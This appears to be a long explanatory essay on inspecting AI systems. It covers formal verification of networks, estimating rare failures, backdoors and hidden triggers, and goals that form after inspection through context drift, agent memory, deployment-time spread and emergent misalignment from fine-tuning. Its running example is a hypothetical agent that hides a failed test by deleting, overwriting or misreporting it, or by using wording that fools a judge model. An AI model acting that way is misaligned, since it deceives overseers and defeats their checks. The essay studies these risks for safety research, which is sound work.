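A proof that a network behaves acceptably on every input in a set U would cover any trigger in U, so inspectors wouldn't need to guess the trigger or wait for it to appear. The safe version of the twenty-switch network, in which the second unit subtracts 20 instead of 19, has a one-sentence proof. The switches can't add up to more than 20, so the unit never becomes positive and y always equals x1.

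Certifying a language model this way is much harder. The computation may take too long, people may be unable to write down what "acceptable" means, and a proof about the network may leave out something else that matters.

### Where Rice's theorem applies

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation, states that no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has a given non-trivial semantic property. A semantic property depends on what a program does, not on how it is written, and it is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. The theorem seems at first to make it impossible to certify a network's behavior by formal proof.

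No algorithm can determine for every agent whether it would ever delete the record of a failed test. If one could, we could use it to find out whether any program P eventually stops. We would write an agent that runs P in isolation and deletes such a record only after P finishes, then check whether that agent would ever delete the record. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can determine whether every program stops.

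Rice's theorem doesn't apply to a single forward pass, because its proof requires programs that may run forever, and a forward pass through a fixed network has a set number of steps. With a finite vocabulary and a maximum context length, the number of possible inputs is also finite, so in principle an inspector could run them all. The obstacle is the amount of computation, since a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens allows about 10^4692 contexts of 1,000 tokens.

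The theorem does apply to agents in general. If software repeatedly calls a network, lets it run code, and saves its notes, with no limit on time or storage, the whole system can carry out any computation. Fixed limits on both would make the system finite, though still far too large to check case by case.

Even where the theorem applies, it only rules out a method that gives the right answer for every program. People can still prove things about a particular agent, and they can build a checker that never approves an unsafe program if they accept that it will reject some safe ones.

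### Hard in the worst case

A smarter method than trying every input might still settle the question for a finite network. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. This means that anyone can quickly check whether a given input violates the property, but no known algorithm always finds such an input quickly when one exists. A fast algorithm for any NP-complete problem would give a fast algorithm for all of them.

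Verification is difficult because ReLU units can express logical rules. For example, the rule "switch 1 is on, or switch 2 is on, or switch 3 is off" fails exactly when ReLU(x3 − x1 − x2) equals 1. A network can use one such unit for each rule and output 1 only if no rule fails. To determine whether the output is ever 1, a verifier must determine whether any setting of the switches satisfies all the rules, which is an NP-complete problem.

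Unless P = NP, which few computer scientists believe, every verifier that always gives a definite answer will take impractically long on some networks. A particular trained network may still be quick to verify. An attacker can build hard cases deliberately, as undetectable backdoors show, but ordinary training doesn't optimize for them.

Katz and colleagues demonstrated the difference on 45 networks, each with 300 ReLU units, from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. A ReLU unit is either active, when it passes its input through, or inactive, when it outputs zero. Once a verifier has fixed the state of every unit, standard methods for linear equations and inequalities can solve the remaining problem quickly. But 300 units have 2^300 combinations of states, or about 2 × 10^90.

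Their algorithm, Reluplex, avoids listing the combinations by starting with values that may break some of the ReLU rules and repairing the violations one at a time. It considers a unit's two states separately only when repairs aren't enough, and for many units it never has to. Earlier specialized tools could handle perhaps 10 to 20 hidden units. Reluplex proved, for example, that the networks always report no conflict when the other aircraft is sufficiently far away.

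### Bounds and branches

Most current verifiers combine two ideas that the toy network can illustrate. One is to calculate with ranges instead of single values, which is called interval arithmetic. Each switch is somewhere between 0 and 1, so h1 is also between 0 and 1. The sum inside the second unit is between −19 and 1, so h2 is between 0 and 1. Combining the extremes gives

0 − 2·1 ≤ y ≤ 1 − 2·0,

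so y is between −2 and 1. This took a few operations and covers every input, but the true minimum is −1. An output of −2 would require h1 = 0 and h2 = 1 at the same time. That can't happen, because h1 is zero only when the first switch is off, and h2 is positive only when every switch is on. Interval arithmetic forgot that both units depend on x1.

The other idea is to split the problem into cases when the bounds are too loose. Splitting on x1 gives:

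| Case | h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| First switch off | 0 | 0, because the other switches add up to at most 19 | 0 |
| First switch on | 1 | between 0 and 1 | between −1 and 1 |

Together, the two cases prove that y is never below −1, and this bound is exact. In this procedure, called branch and bound, the verifier computes bounds for a whole region of inputs, discards the region if the bounds are good enough, and otherwise divides it and repeats.

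The same procedure refutes the claim that y is never negative. The verifier discards the case where the first switch is off and splits the other case on x2. If the second switch is off, h2 is zero and y is 1, so the claim also holds there. After twenty splits, only the setting with every switch on is left, and running the network on it gives −1. The verifier finds the trigger by examining 21 final cases instead of 1,048,576.

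If the switches were dimmers that could take any value from 0 to 1, there would be infinitely many inputs, but the verifier would again need only one split, this time on the state of the second unit. While that unit is inactive, y = x1, which is never negative. While it is active, y = 38 − x1 − 2(x2 + ... + x20), which is lowest when every dimmer is at 1, where it equals −1.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest comparison of such tools. α,β-CROWN won against twelve others. It uses branch and bound but replaces plain intervals with linear formulas. In the toy, h2 is at most one twentieth of the number of switches that are on, so y is at least x1 minus a tenth of that number, which gives a lower bound of −1.9. This is only slightly better than −2, but loose bounds in one layer loosen the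 next layer's bounds, so small improvements matter in a deep network. α,β-CROWN also adjusts its formulas to tighten the bounds and uses what each split implies about the rest of the network.

The competition gives each tool a network, a property and a time limit. A typical property is that no change smaller than some ε to one picture alters its classification. Tools earn 10 points for a correct answer and lose 150 for a wrong one, because a verifier that sometimes proves false claims would be dangerous. The time limits for the problems in a benchmark can total at most six hours.

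The winning tool supports transformers, and one benchmark uses a vision transformer, but Ladner and colleagues still describe verifying neural networks as an open problem. A proof about small changes to one picture also covers much less than a proof about everything a language model might read. Two prompts that differ by one word can call for very different answers, so there is no obvious small region around a prompt where the model should behave the same way.

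Many verifiers assume exact real-number arithmetic, but computers round at every step, and different software may round differently. The organizers therefore checked each proposed counterexample by running the network in one fixed software environment. They acknowledge that cases extremely close to the boundary could still come out differently in another environment. A certificate should cover the arithmetic that the deployed system performs.

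### Proofs that use an explanation

An inspector who understands how a network works may be able to prove something about it with much less computation. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using 151 small transformers. Each had one attention module and no multi-layer perceptron, and had learned to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63.

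The researchers worked out that the models pay more attention to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to. Raising a number by one multiplied the attention it received by about 3.4. They then wrote proofs that used more or less of this explanation. Each proof established a minimum accuracy over all 64^4 (16,777,216) possible inputs. The averages across the models were:

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
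|---|---|---|
| Run every input | about 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Separate the model's paths and check combinations of up to three different numbers | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | about 2 million | 70.2% |

Understanding the models cut the computation needed for the proof by a factor of about four million, while weakening the guarantee by less than five percentage points. Further reductions were much smaller and weakened the guarantee a great deal.

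Gross and colleagues attribute the losses largely to parts of the model that look like noise. Suppose, for example, that the right answer leads by 0.5 and ten unexplained parts can each shift the scores by 0.1 in either direction. If their effects are unrelated, they typically add up to about 0.3, and the answer is usually right. But a proof has to allow for all ten shifting the scores the same way, for a total of 1, which would reverse the answer. In a model with many layers, these worst cases compound until the guarantee is worthless.

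The method is attractive for auditing because nobody has to trust the explanation. The general part of each proof holds for any weights, so a wrong explanation can weaken the guarantee but cannot make it false. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs as a way to judge explanations that researchers obtained by other means. A verifier program takes in the weights and the explanation and returns a worst-case bound on performance. Jaburi and colleagues (2025), among others, later used the same method.

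However, these guarantees concern average accuracy. A minimum of 95.3% allows almost 790,000 wrong answers, and a single one is enough for a backdoor. Random testing would also measure the average more precisely, usually to within a tenth of a percentage point with 10,000 runs. A compact proof offers certainty instead of high confidence, and it shows that reasoning can replace some of the runs. But to rule out a hidden trigger, it would have to guarantee 100% accuracy, with no allowance for noise.

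### Estimating outputs too rare to sample

If a proof is out of reach, an inspector might still estimate how likely a failure is, even when it is too rare to show up in tests. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, define the task as estimating

Pr[C(M(x)) = 1], with x drawn from D,

where M is the model, C is a formal test that returns 1 for the behavior in question, and D is a stated distribution of inputs.

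Their first approach, importance sampling, makes the failure common and then corrects for the change. In the toy example, an inspector could turn each switch on with probability 0.95 instead of one half, so that all twenty are on in about 36% of runs. The inspector then multiplies each of those runs by the ratio of its probability under fair sampling to its probability under the altered sampling, about 2.7 × 10^-6. The average comes out at the correct rate of one in 1,048,576.

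It is hard to know which inputs to favor. Wu and Hilton use gradients, which measure how a small change to each part of the input would affect the output. In the toy example, gradients would mislead an inspector looking for the lowest output. While h2 is zero, only the first switch affects y, and turning it off lowers y, so the inspector would turn off a switch that the trigger needs.

Their other approach records activations on ordinary inputs and extrapolates to unusual ones, without finding a failure. The sum of the toy's switches averages 10 with a standard deviation of about 2.24. A bell curve with those values puts the chance of a sum of 20 or more at about 3.9 in a million. The true figure is 0.95 in a million, so the estimate is about four times too high, which is reasonable for a method that may never have seen the trigger. Their main version splits each recorded list of activations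 into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part, so 65,536 recordings yield more than four billion artificial ones.

Wu and Hilton tested importance sampling and extrapolation on transformers with one, two and four layers. They chose single-word outputs with probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-5, which they had measured by running each model more than four billion times on inputs from each distribution. Importance sampling gave the best estimates, and both approaches beat ordinary sampling. Extrapolation remains interesting because it can work where finding an input by search is infeasible. Their example is a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a particular hash, but it is easy to estimate the probability of that hash by treating the output as random.

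*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. In the toy example, about 2% of settings have at least 15 switches on, about 1% of those have at least 18 on, and about 0.5% of those have all twenty on. Each fraction is easy to measure, and multiplying them gives the probability that all twenty are on. The paper's method does this with activations instead of text. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, it beat the best earlier extrapolation method on the one- and four-layer models and nearly tied it on the two-layer model. But it draws activations from a fitted distribution, so its estimates can be wrong if that distribution doesn't match the activations that real text produces.

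In principle, a good enough estimate of the probability of failure could amount to a proof. If D gives every input the system might receive a probability of at least δ, and the total probability of failure is below δ, then the system fails on none of those inputs. Wu and Hilton suggest a related plan for a model that behaves well only in training, using a distribution that gives some probability to anything the model might encounter after release. But covering even every four-token phrase from a vocabulary of 49,152 would require δ to be about 1.7 × 10^-19 or less, ten orders of magnitude below the smallest probabilities in the experiments. The methods also produce estimates, which can be too low, while a certificate needs an upper bound on the probability of failure.

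### There is no formula for "disloyal"

All these methods need a formal statement of the property. Hillel Wayne, who teaches formal methods, writes in *What TLA+ can and can't check* (2026) that "to verify a property, we need to have a property to verify!" In the toy example, the property was y = x1. For the aircraft networks, it was a condition on distances, speeds and the network's advice, all numbers in the input or output.

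Suppose a company wants proof that its software agent is not disloyal, meaning that it never works against the people it serves. If the agent deletes the record of a failed test, that may be disloyal, or it may be what the user wanted, for example because the record was a duplicate. The answer can depend on what the user would have approved, on facts missing from the input, and on what the agent was trying to achieve. People can disagree about these things even when they can see every token. No agreed formula can take the input and output and correctly identify disloyalty.

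The company could choose a narrower property, such as "the agent never issues a command that deletes a file in the test folder." This is precise, but an agent that wanted to hide a failure could overwrite the file, change the test so that it passes, or write a misleading summary. Each new rule blocks one method, and nobody knows how to list them all.

Comparing two runs of the network might do better. Ladner and colleagues report that the competition's new specification language can state properties that involve several runs of the same network. A company might require that the agent report a failure the same way whether or not the project looks staged. This avoids defining loyalty, but someone still has to define "looks staged" and "the same way," and an agent that lies in both situations would also pass.

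Another option is to define the property by a second model's output. Wu and Hilton note that "writes buggy code" could be formalized as GPT-4 answering yes when asked whether the code contains bugs. The property is then precise enough to estimate or, in principle, prove. But a proof would establish only that the second model never flags the agent's output. If some wording causes the second model to miss a concealed failure, the certified agent may use that wording, and the proof would still be valid.

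The specification could also refer to the agent's internal state, for example by requiring that no goal of concealment ever becomes active. But there is no agreed account of what such a goal is, a problem that also hampers weight scans. A proof could rely on a particular probe to detect the goal, but it would then inherit all of the probe's mistakes.

Engineers have the same problem with ordinary software, though it is usually less severe. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026), Keles compares a database to a car's engine and a user interface to its seat. Engineers can say fairly precisely what an engine should do, but a good seat depends on taste and who is sitting in it. An agent's loyalty seems closer to the seat, although parts of it, such as never sending a password to a stranger, are more like the engine.

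### What proofs about software cover

AI has recently made it much easier to prove properties of ordinary software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Jason Gross and Rajashree Agrawal, who helped write the paper, also led the work on compact proofs for transformers.

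EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that built on existing fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of unusual inputs to see whether it crashes. For 239 of these test programs, Claude proved that no input under 64 megabytes could cause a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. A small, trusted part of the proof checker Rocq then confirmed each proof. The work took a few weeks.

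The number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits, so an enormous U does not by itself make a proof impossible. Rice's theorem did not prevent the proof either, because the team needed proofs only for particular programs, and it published specifications it could not prove for some others.

Software is easier to verify than a trained network for two reasons. First, programmers write it in parts that have stated purposes, which the parts of a trained network lack, and a proof can establish what one part does and reuse that fact wherever the program calls it. Second, "does not crash" means the same thing for nearly every program, so the team didn't have to decide what each library was for.

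The guarantee is correspondingly narrow, covering only single-threaded programs on one type of processor, with a mathematical model of Linux and a fixed amount of memory. EconoTimes notes that it does not rule out other bugs in the libraries; for example, a compression library could pass and still return the wrong file.

More ambitious properties need longer specifications. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo et al., 2026) describes how Google DeepMind's AI agents proved security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal, including that its initial key exchange keeps the keys secret. A computer checks the roughly 6.5 million lines of proof, but people have to trust the roughly 26,000 lines of specifications and processor descriptions that the proofs rest on. A serious mistake in those specifications or descriptions could make the proofs irrelevant to the real app.

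Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the bottleneck becomes specifying the right properties and modeling the system correctly. Their employer sells verification services, but the two projects support the point. Keles goes further and wants people to name the properties they have verified instead of talking about "formally verified software". This would also help with networks, since "verified" could cover anything from small changes in one image to every context the system accepts.

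People can easily mistake proofs about the software that runs a network for proofs about the network itself. Suppose engineers prove that the program that loads the agent's weights and runs its forward passes never crashes, whatever the weights are. This would be valuable, because a crash could give an attacker a way into the computer. But the proof would hold equally for an honest agent, a backdoored one and one with random weights, so the engineers couldn't use it to determine whether the agent hides failed tests.

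A proof can also be useful because it holds for any weights. Engineers could keep test results in a log to which the agent can only add entries, and prove that no sequence of commands from the agent can alter or remove one. They could do this without knowing the agent's goals, and the guarantee would hold even if the agent had triggers that nobody had found. The agent could still tell its users that it had passed a test it failed, but it could not remove the record of the failure.

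## Goals that form after the inspection

An inspection result, even a proof, applies to a system as it was when somebody examined it. Suppose an inspector examines a software agent in January and correctly reports that it has no harmful goal, either active or stored. In March, the agent learns that one more failure will end its project, so it decides to hide a failed test and deletes the record. The inspector made no mistake, because the goal of hiding the failure did not exist in January.

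Rulers have the same problem with officials. A king appoints a treasurer who is sincerely loyal, so even a perfect lie detector at his interview would find nothing wrong. Three years later the treasurer has gambling debts, knows that nobody reads the accounts, and starts to steal. If he would always have stolen under such pressure, Audi's distinction would class this as a readiness to form the goal, which the king could in principle have discovered at the interview. If his years in office changed him, he didn't yet have that readiness at the interview, so the king could not have discovered it.

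With an AI system it is easier to tell these cases apart, because engineers know what has changed:

| What changes after the inspection | Could the inspector have found the disposition to form the goal? |
|---|---|
| The context the network reads, while its weights stay fixed | Yes, in principle. It was already in the weights |
| An external memory, which fills up while the weights stay fixed | Partly. The network's response to any given memory was already fixed, but the memory did not exist yet |
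| The weights | Not necessarily. The network that the inspector examined is no longer in use |

### What a ruler lacks

A king can't rerun three years of his treasurer's life without the debts, but an inspector can run this kind of experiment on an AI. In an essay from the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that controlled experiments on people are slow, expensive and limited by ethics and law. Developers can test an AI on an enormous variety of inputs, vary one detail at a time, and repeat the tests whenever they change the system. They can also keep a full record of what it read and did. If the agent deletes a test record, they can restore its exact state from an hour earlier, remove the message about the project's future, and see whether it still deletes the record.

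Developers don't have a list of the situations an AI will face after the inspection. Carlsmith notes that they can't currently test how an AI would behave if someone had really cured cancer, and may be unable to run enough tasks that take months to finish. Other situations are too dangerous to create, because an AI that behaved badly in the test would cause the harm the test was meant to prevent.

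The list doesn't have to cover everything imaginable, because an AI only has to behave well in the dangerous situations it actually meets. Carlsmith is confident that a close friend would not commit murder given the chance, even though the friend has never had the chance. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* also helps somewhat, by measuring how risky each query in a small sample is and extrapolating to the far larger number of queries in deployment. But this works best when the later queries resemble the sample, and a treasurer who first falls into gambling debt after his interview is in a situation unlike anything the interview covered.

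### New context, same weights

If the weights stay fixed after an inspection in January, the network still computes the same function in March. If a message about the end of the project leads the agent to form a goal of concealment in March, the same message would have done so in January. The inspector could have found this by running a copy of the network on that message, or perhaps by reading the weights.

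Experiments confirm that a long context can change a model's positions considerably. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models the same question before and after a task. In one task, two models argued opposite sides for ten rounds, about moral dilemmas and about requests that one of them would accept and the other refuse. Afterward, GPT-5 had changed its stated position 54.7% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 24.9%. In another task that involved only reading, with up to 80,000 words per topic, Grok 4 changed its answers to 27.2% of political questions.

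The models' actions changed too. When they had to choose between tools that implied different positions, GPT-5's choices shifted 40.6% of the time after a debate. In longer exchanges, the models' stated positions changed early and then settled, while their actions kept changing.

An inspector who recorded only a model's opening position in Geng and colleagues' debates would often have been wrong about its position ten rounds later. Changing one's mind after an argument is not a fault, however, and Geng and colleagues chose questions on which models tend to disagree, so firmer commitments may be more stable.

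Other researchers have looked for changes of character, usually called persona drift. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a 2024 study that found significant drift in an older Llama model after only eight rounds of conversation with itself. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measured drift in the activations of three open models. They averaged each model's activations over answers it gave as its usual self, then subtracted the average over answers it gave while playing 275 roles, such as a ghost or a consultant. The resulting direction shows how close the model is to its normal assistant character.

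In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, the models stayed close to the assistant character while helping with code or writing. They moved away from it when users discussed emotional troubles or pressed them about their own awareness. Models further from the character were more likely to comply with a harmful request on the next turn, although the correlation was moderate (0.39 to 0.52).

The user's latest message accounted for 53–77% of the variation in where the next reply fell along this direction, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position depends mostly on the latest message and less on its previous position, although each message also reflects the conversation so far. An apparent slow change of character may therefore be largely a series of reactions to users' latest messages. If so, the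 whole pattern was in the weights from the start, and an inspector who tried the right messages could have found it then.

In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) copied the context of a real 9,643-step coding session at twelve points. They asked each copy some unrelated questions and then discarded it, so the questions could not affect the session. They also asked the same questions after meaningless filler of the same length. When asked about its favorite programming language, one model said after the filler that it had no preferences, but chose Python after the real session. On a scale from 0 to 3 for how much the answers sounded like a standard assistant, 17 of 23 models lost at least 0.3 points.

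This is a change in manner, and nothing suggests that the models acquired new goals. The change was often present at the earliest point measured, and text from unrelated sessions had a similar effect. A single short reminder of how the assistant should behave restored the usual manner in nearly all models tested.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) studies something closer to goals. Its agents managed a simulated stock portfolio with instructions to maximize profit, while messages from others urged them to reduce emissions instead. Over 30 steps, every model except the older GPT-4o-mini followed its instructions almost perfectly. Newer models then took over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted, with its full history in their context. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift. Only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently across versions of the experiment.

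A treasurer with the same weakness would refuse every bribe but continue the false accounts his predecessor left. An inspector who tested these models from a fresh start would have passed nearly all of them. The weakness was detectable, but only by an inspector who thought to give a good agent a bad agent's work.

### Memory that outlasts the conversation

Many agents save notes and read them back later. The twenty-switch network shows how saved changes can add up to a failure. Suppose each visitor to a building turns on one switch at random and nobody turns any off. After about 72 visitors on average, all twenty will be on and the network will fail. An inspector who assumed random settings would have expected this once in a million runs. The network fails even though it hasn't changed and no visitor did anything unusual, because the switches stay on between visits.

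*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports a large effect of this kind in a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent worked through a standard set of programming problems three times and wrote down strategies to reuse. Before this, it refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. With the same weights but with the strategies in its context, it refused 54.4%, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

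Researchers gave seven leading models invented records of past cases, including how well each action had been received. One medical agent told a user who had been shot to take deep breaths, because the records showed that reassurance had worked well before. In more than 60% of cases, models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the action with the best record over the one that served the user. The researchers wrote the records to elicit this behavior, so the figure does not estimate how often it happens in ordinary use. The agent's apparent aim of doing whatever earned approval last time came from the records it was given, and it is much like the goal of looking successful to graders.

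A memory file is easier to inspect than a set of weights because people can usually read it, and they can delete harmful entries. But every entry may be true and harmless by itself, like a note that a customer was pleased with a refund. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) stored ordinary preferences, such as impatience or a concern for cost, and then gave agents tasks to which they did not apply. Across eight models, these preferences degraded the agents' tool settings at rates of 0.38 to 0.83, compared with 0.05 to 0.12 for neutral memories. An inspector therefore has to run the network with the file and see what it does, as well as search the file for bad entries.

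### What risk reports leave out

Copies of one model may also read the same files, so a goal that forms in one copy could reach others. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, a 2026 post from an AI safety research group, argues that this deserves more attention. AI companies' risk reports often rely on tests run before deployment. An AI might pass those tests because its motives are mostly benign, then adopt a harmful goal on rare inputs that occur only in real use, such as an unusually ambitious task. If the goal is long-term, the AI has a reason to pass it on. As an example of a trait that spread in use, the post cites the chatbot Grok, which for a period often called itself "MechaHitler" on X.

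Redwood considers this the most plausible near-term route to an AI that consistently works against its developers. It also considered the outcome quite unlikely with the models of the time, because they were too unreliable and were poor at stealth and long-term planning. Redwood expects these limits to weaken as models improve, so a company's uneventful earlier deployments are weaker evidence that each more capable model will be safe.

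Redwood considers the analysis of the problem in Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos reasonable, but criticizes the report's overall assessment for not mentioning it. Redwood asks only that reports treat the spread of harmful goals as a separate risk and consider whether an AI's motives will stay as they were on the day of release. An inspection can be entirely correct about the motives on that day without giving any reason to expect them to last.

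### When the weights change

Even a proof that a network has no backdoor may not apply after the network is updated. If an update changes the 20 in the safe version of the twenty-switch network to 19, the proof is still correct about the old network, but the new one has a backdoor.

*When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) describes a coding assistant that updates its weights as people use it. Some users object when it refuses a request, and most of them have good reasons, such as authorized security work. If the assistant learns from what satisfies users, it will gradually refuse less, even if no one attacks it. Such a system would be a real example of C. B. Martin's fink, since asking it a question can alter the disposition that the question was meant to test.

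The article, published in January 2026, adds that the most advanced models were not yet learning this way at scale. By March, a less extreme version was in use at Cursor, a company that makes programming tools. Cursor described training its coding model on live interactions with users and producing a new version every five hours. If an inspection of that model took a week, Cursor would have produced more than thirty newer versions by the time it ended.

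Further training can change much more than the behavior it targets. In 2025, Betley and other researchers found that a model trained to write insecure code also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming (recounted in Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). They called this emergent misalignment.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the effect but question how robust it is. They trained models back and forth between bad and good behavior and found that the results depended heavily on superficial features of the data. When they controlled for response length, the rapid recovery that others had reported mostly disappeared. The internal changes that were supposed to accompany the misalignment did not consistently do so, which means an inspector could not rely on them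 as a warning sign.

A network's dispositions include how it would respond to further training. The old weights, the new data and the training procedure, including its random numbers, together determine the new weights, so an inspector who had all of them could train a copy and examine it for new goals. An inspector in January cannot do this if the network will be trained on data produced in March.

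The effect of fine-tuning seems to depend most on the data. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested forecasts on more than 5,000 questions about whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset would significantly increase a given failure, such as flattery or deception. Leading models that guessed after reading a sample of the data had AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.65, where 0.5 is chance. Models that forecast their own changes did worse than chance. A system that had an AI audit the dataset, then combined its ratings with two background rates, reached 0.80 on models and datasets it had not seen. The choice of dataset made more difference than the choice of model, and a model's tendency to the failure before training was only a weak clue. The failures were wrong choices on multiple-choice questions, so the forecasts may not carry over to open conversation.

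The old network's activations contain some relevant information. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded the activations of models with 32 billion weights on a set of questions before fine-tuning. From these recordings, a simple statistical model could account for 20–50% of the variation across questions in how harmful the answers became after fine-tuning. But the researchers fitted it to scores from the fine-tuned models, so an inspector who wanted a forecast would first have to fine-tune a copy on similar data.

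*Persona Vectors* (Runjin Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits, and used them to forecast which training data would shift a trait. Such forecasting is probably the most useful form of inspection for a system that developers are about to update, because they can remove the data before training on it, but they can't do it until they have the data to check.

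### Inspecting again

Because goals can form after an inspection, developers can repeat the whole inspection after each update and compare the results. The Oxford article suggests checking whether the mechanisms behind good behavior remain intact. For example, if researchers had identified fifty features that make a model refuse harmful requests, they could check those features after every update and might notice them weakening before the model's behavior changed. According to the article, no mature tools for this exist.

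Whether old measurements remain valid after an update is partly an open question. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that directions for character traits extracted early in a model's initial training still influenced the finished model in the expected way. The inspector may therefore not have to start over after each update. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), an audit of open models that uses similar directions, leaves open whether its results would survive fine-tuning.

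The Oxford article also proposes a limit on how far a system can drift from the version that passed before it is automatically evaluated again. The difficulty is deciding what to measure. In the twenty-switch network, the change from 20 to 19 barely alters the weights but makes the network unsafe. A limit on changes in behavior would be more meaningful, but it depends on which inputs the evaluators try. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) sets a tolerance for loss of safety over a series of updates, using a measure that tests the model under many small changes to its weights. It notes that this measure takes a lot of computation during training.

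Repeating the same tests may not be enough either. Dubiński and colleagues mixed the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations, as a developer might do by accident. On the standard questions, misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1, even with up to 90% insecure code in the data. But when the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, which resembles the training data, the rates were 22.3% and 31.2% with only 20% insecure code. Training on 10,000 further examples of good behavior did not fully remove the problem.

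In effect, the models had acquired a backdoor that nobody planted. They would have passed a second inspection that reused the questions from the first. Measuring only the rate of misconduct can also miss a change in its kind, since *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that two models with the same rate can be misaligned in entirely different ways.

Developers have an advantage over someone looking for a planted trigger because they know what went into the update, and in these experiments the cues came from the training data. For example, after GPT-4o was trained on recipes in which only the fish dishes were poisonous, 8.7% of its answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were misaligned, compared with none of its answers to a user bored on a road trip. An inspector who had seen the recipes would know to test the model with prompts about fish.

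Inspecting a network more often shortens the gaps between inspections but does not eliminate them. If a goal forms and leads to action within a single conversation, there is no time for another inspection, so only monitoring at run time could detect it.

### A character that lasts

Developers can also try to build systems that change less. In *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?*, Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal (2025) examine the hypothesis that an aligned AI will generally become misaligned after enough modifications, even if developers keep selecting against signs of misalignment. They think it is probably false for the language model agents of the time. They point out that many people keep much the same values for years. They also compare AI agents to the citizens of an imagined regime that catches rebels with brain scans and staged uprisings, and note that many religions and ideologies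 have survived with much less intense methods.

In one simulation, 10,000 AI agents began aligned, and each had its own fixed chance of becoming misaligned at every step. Whenever the developers noticed a misaligned agent, they replaced it with an aligned one whose traits came from the current population. Agents that changed quickly soon disappeared, so those that remained were increasingly stable, and alignment declined only with the logarithm of the number of steps. The loss between steps 10 and 20, for example, was about as large as the loss between steps 20 and 40. When very stable agents were rare at first, however, more misalignment that the developers could not detect built up before the decline slowed.

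The experiments on context also suggest that stability varies and that developers can improve it. GPT-5.1 recovered from another agent's drift when most models did not. Lu and colleagues reduced drift directly, by adjusting a model's activations h whenever they fell too far from the assistant character. If v is the assistant direction, with length 1, and τ is the lowest value allowed, the adjustment is

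h ← h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0).

The adjustment changes h only when h·v is below τ. If h·v is 3 and τ is 5, it adds 2 in the direction of v. In two models, this cut harmful responses to prompts that ask for a dangerous persona by nearly 60%, without lowering scores on four capability tests. The adjustment can't restrain a goal that is compatible with sounding like a helpful assistant, and the software agent's goal of concealment might be such a goal.

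Menon and colleagues warn that agents which hold firmly to their goals may be harder to correct. That risk is worth accepting if the agent was sincerely loyal in January. But if the inspector wrongly judged it loyal then, training it to keep its character would preserve the goal that the inspector missed.
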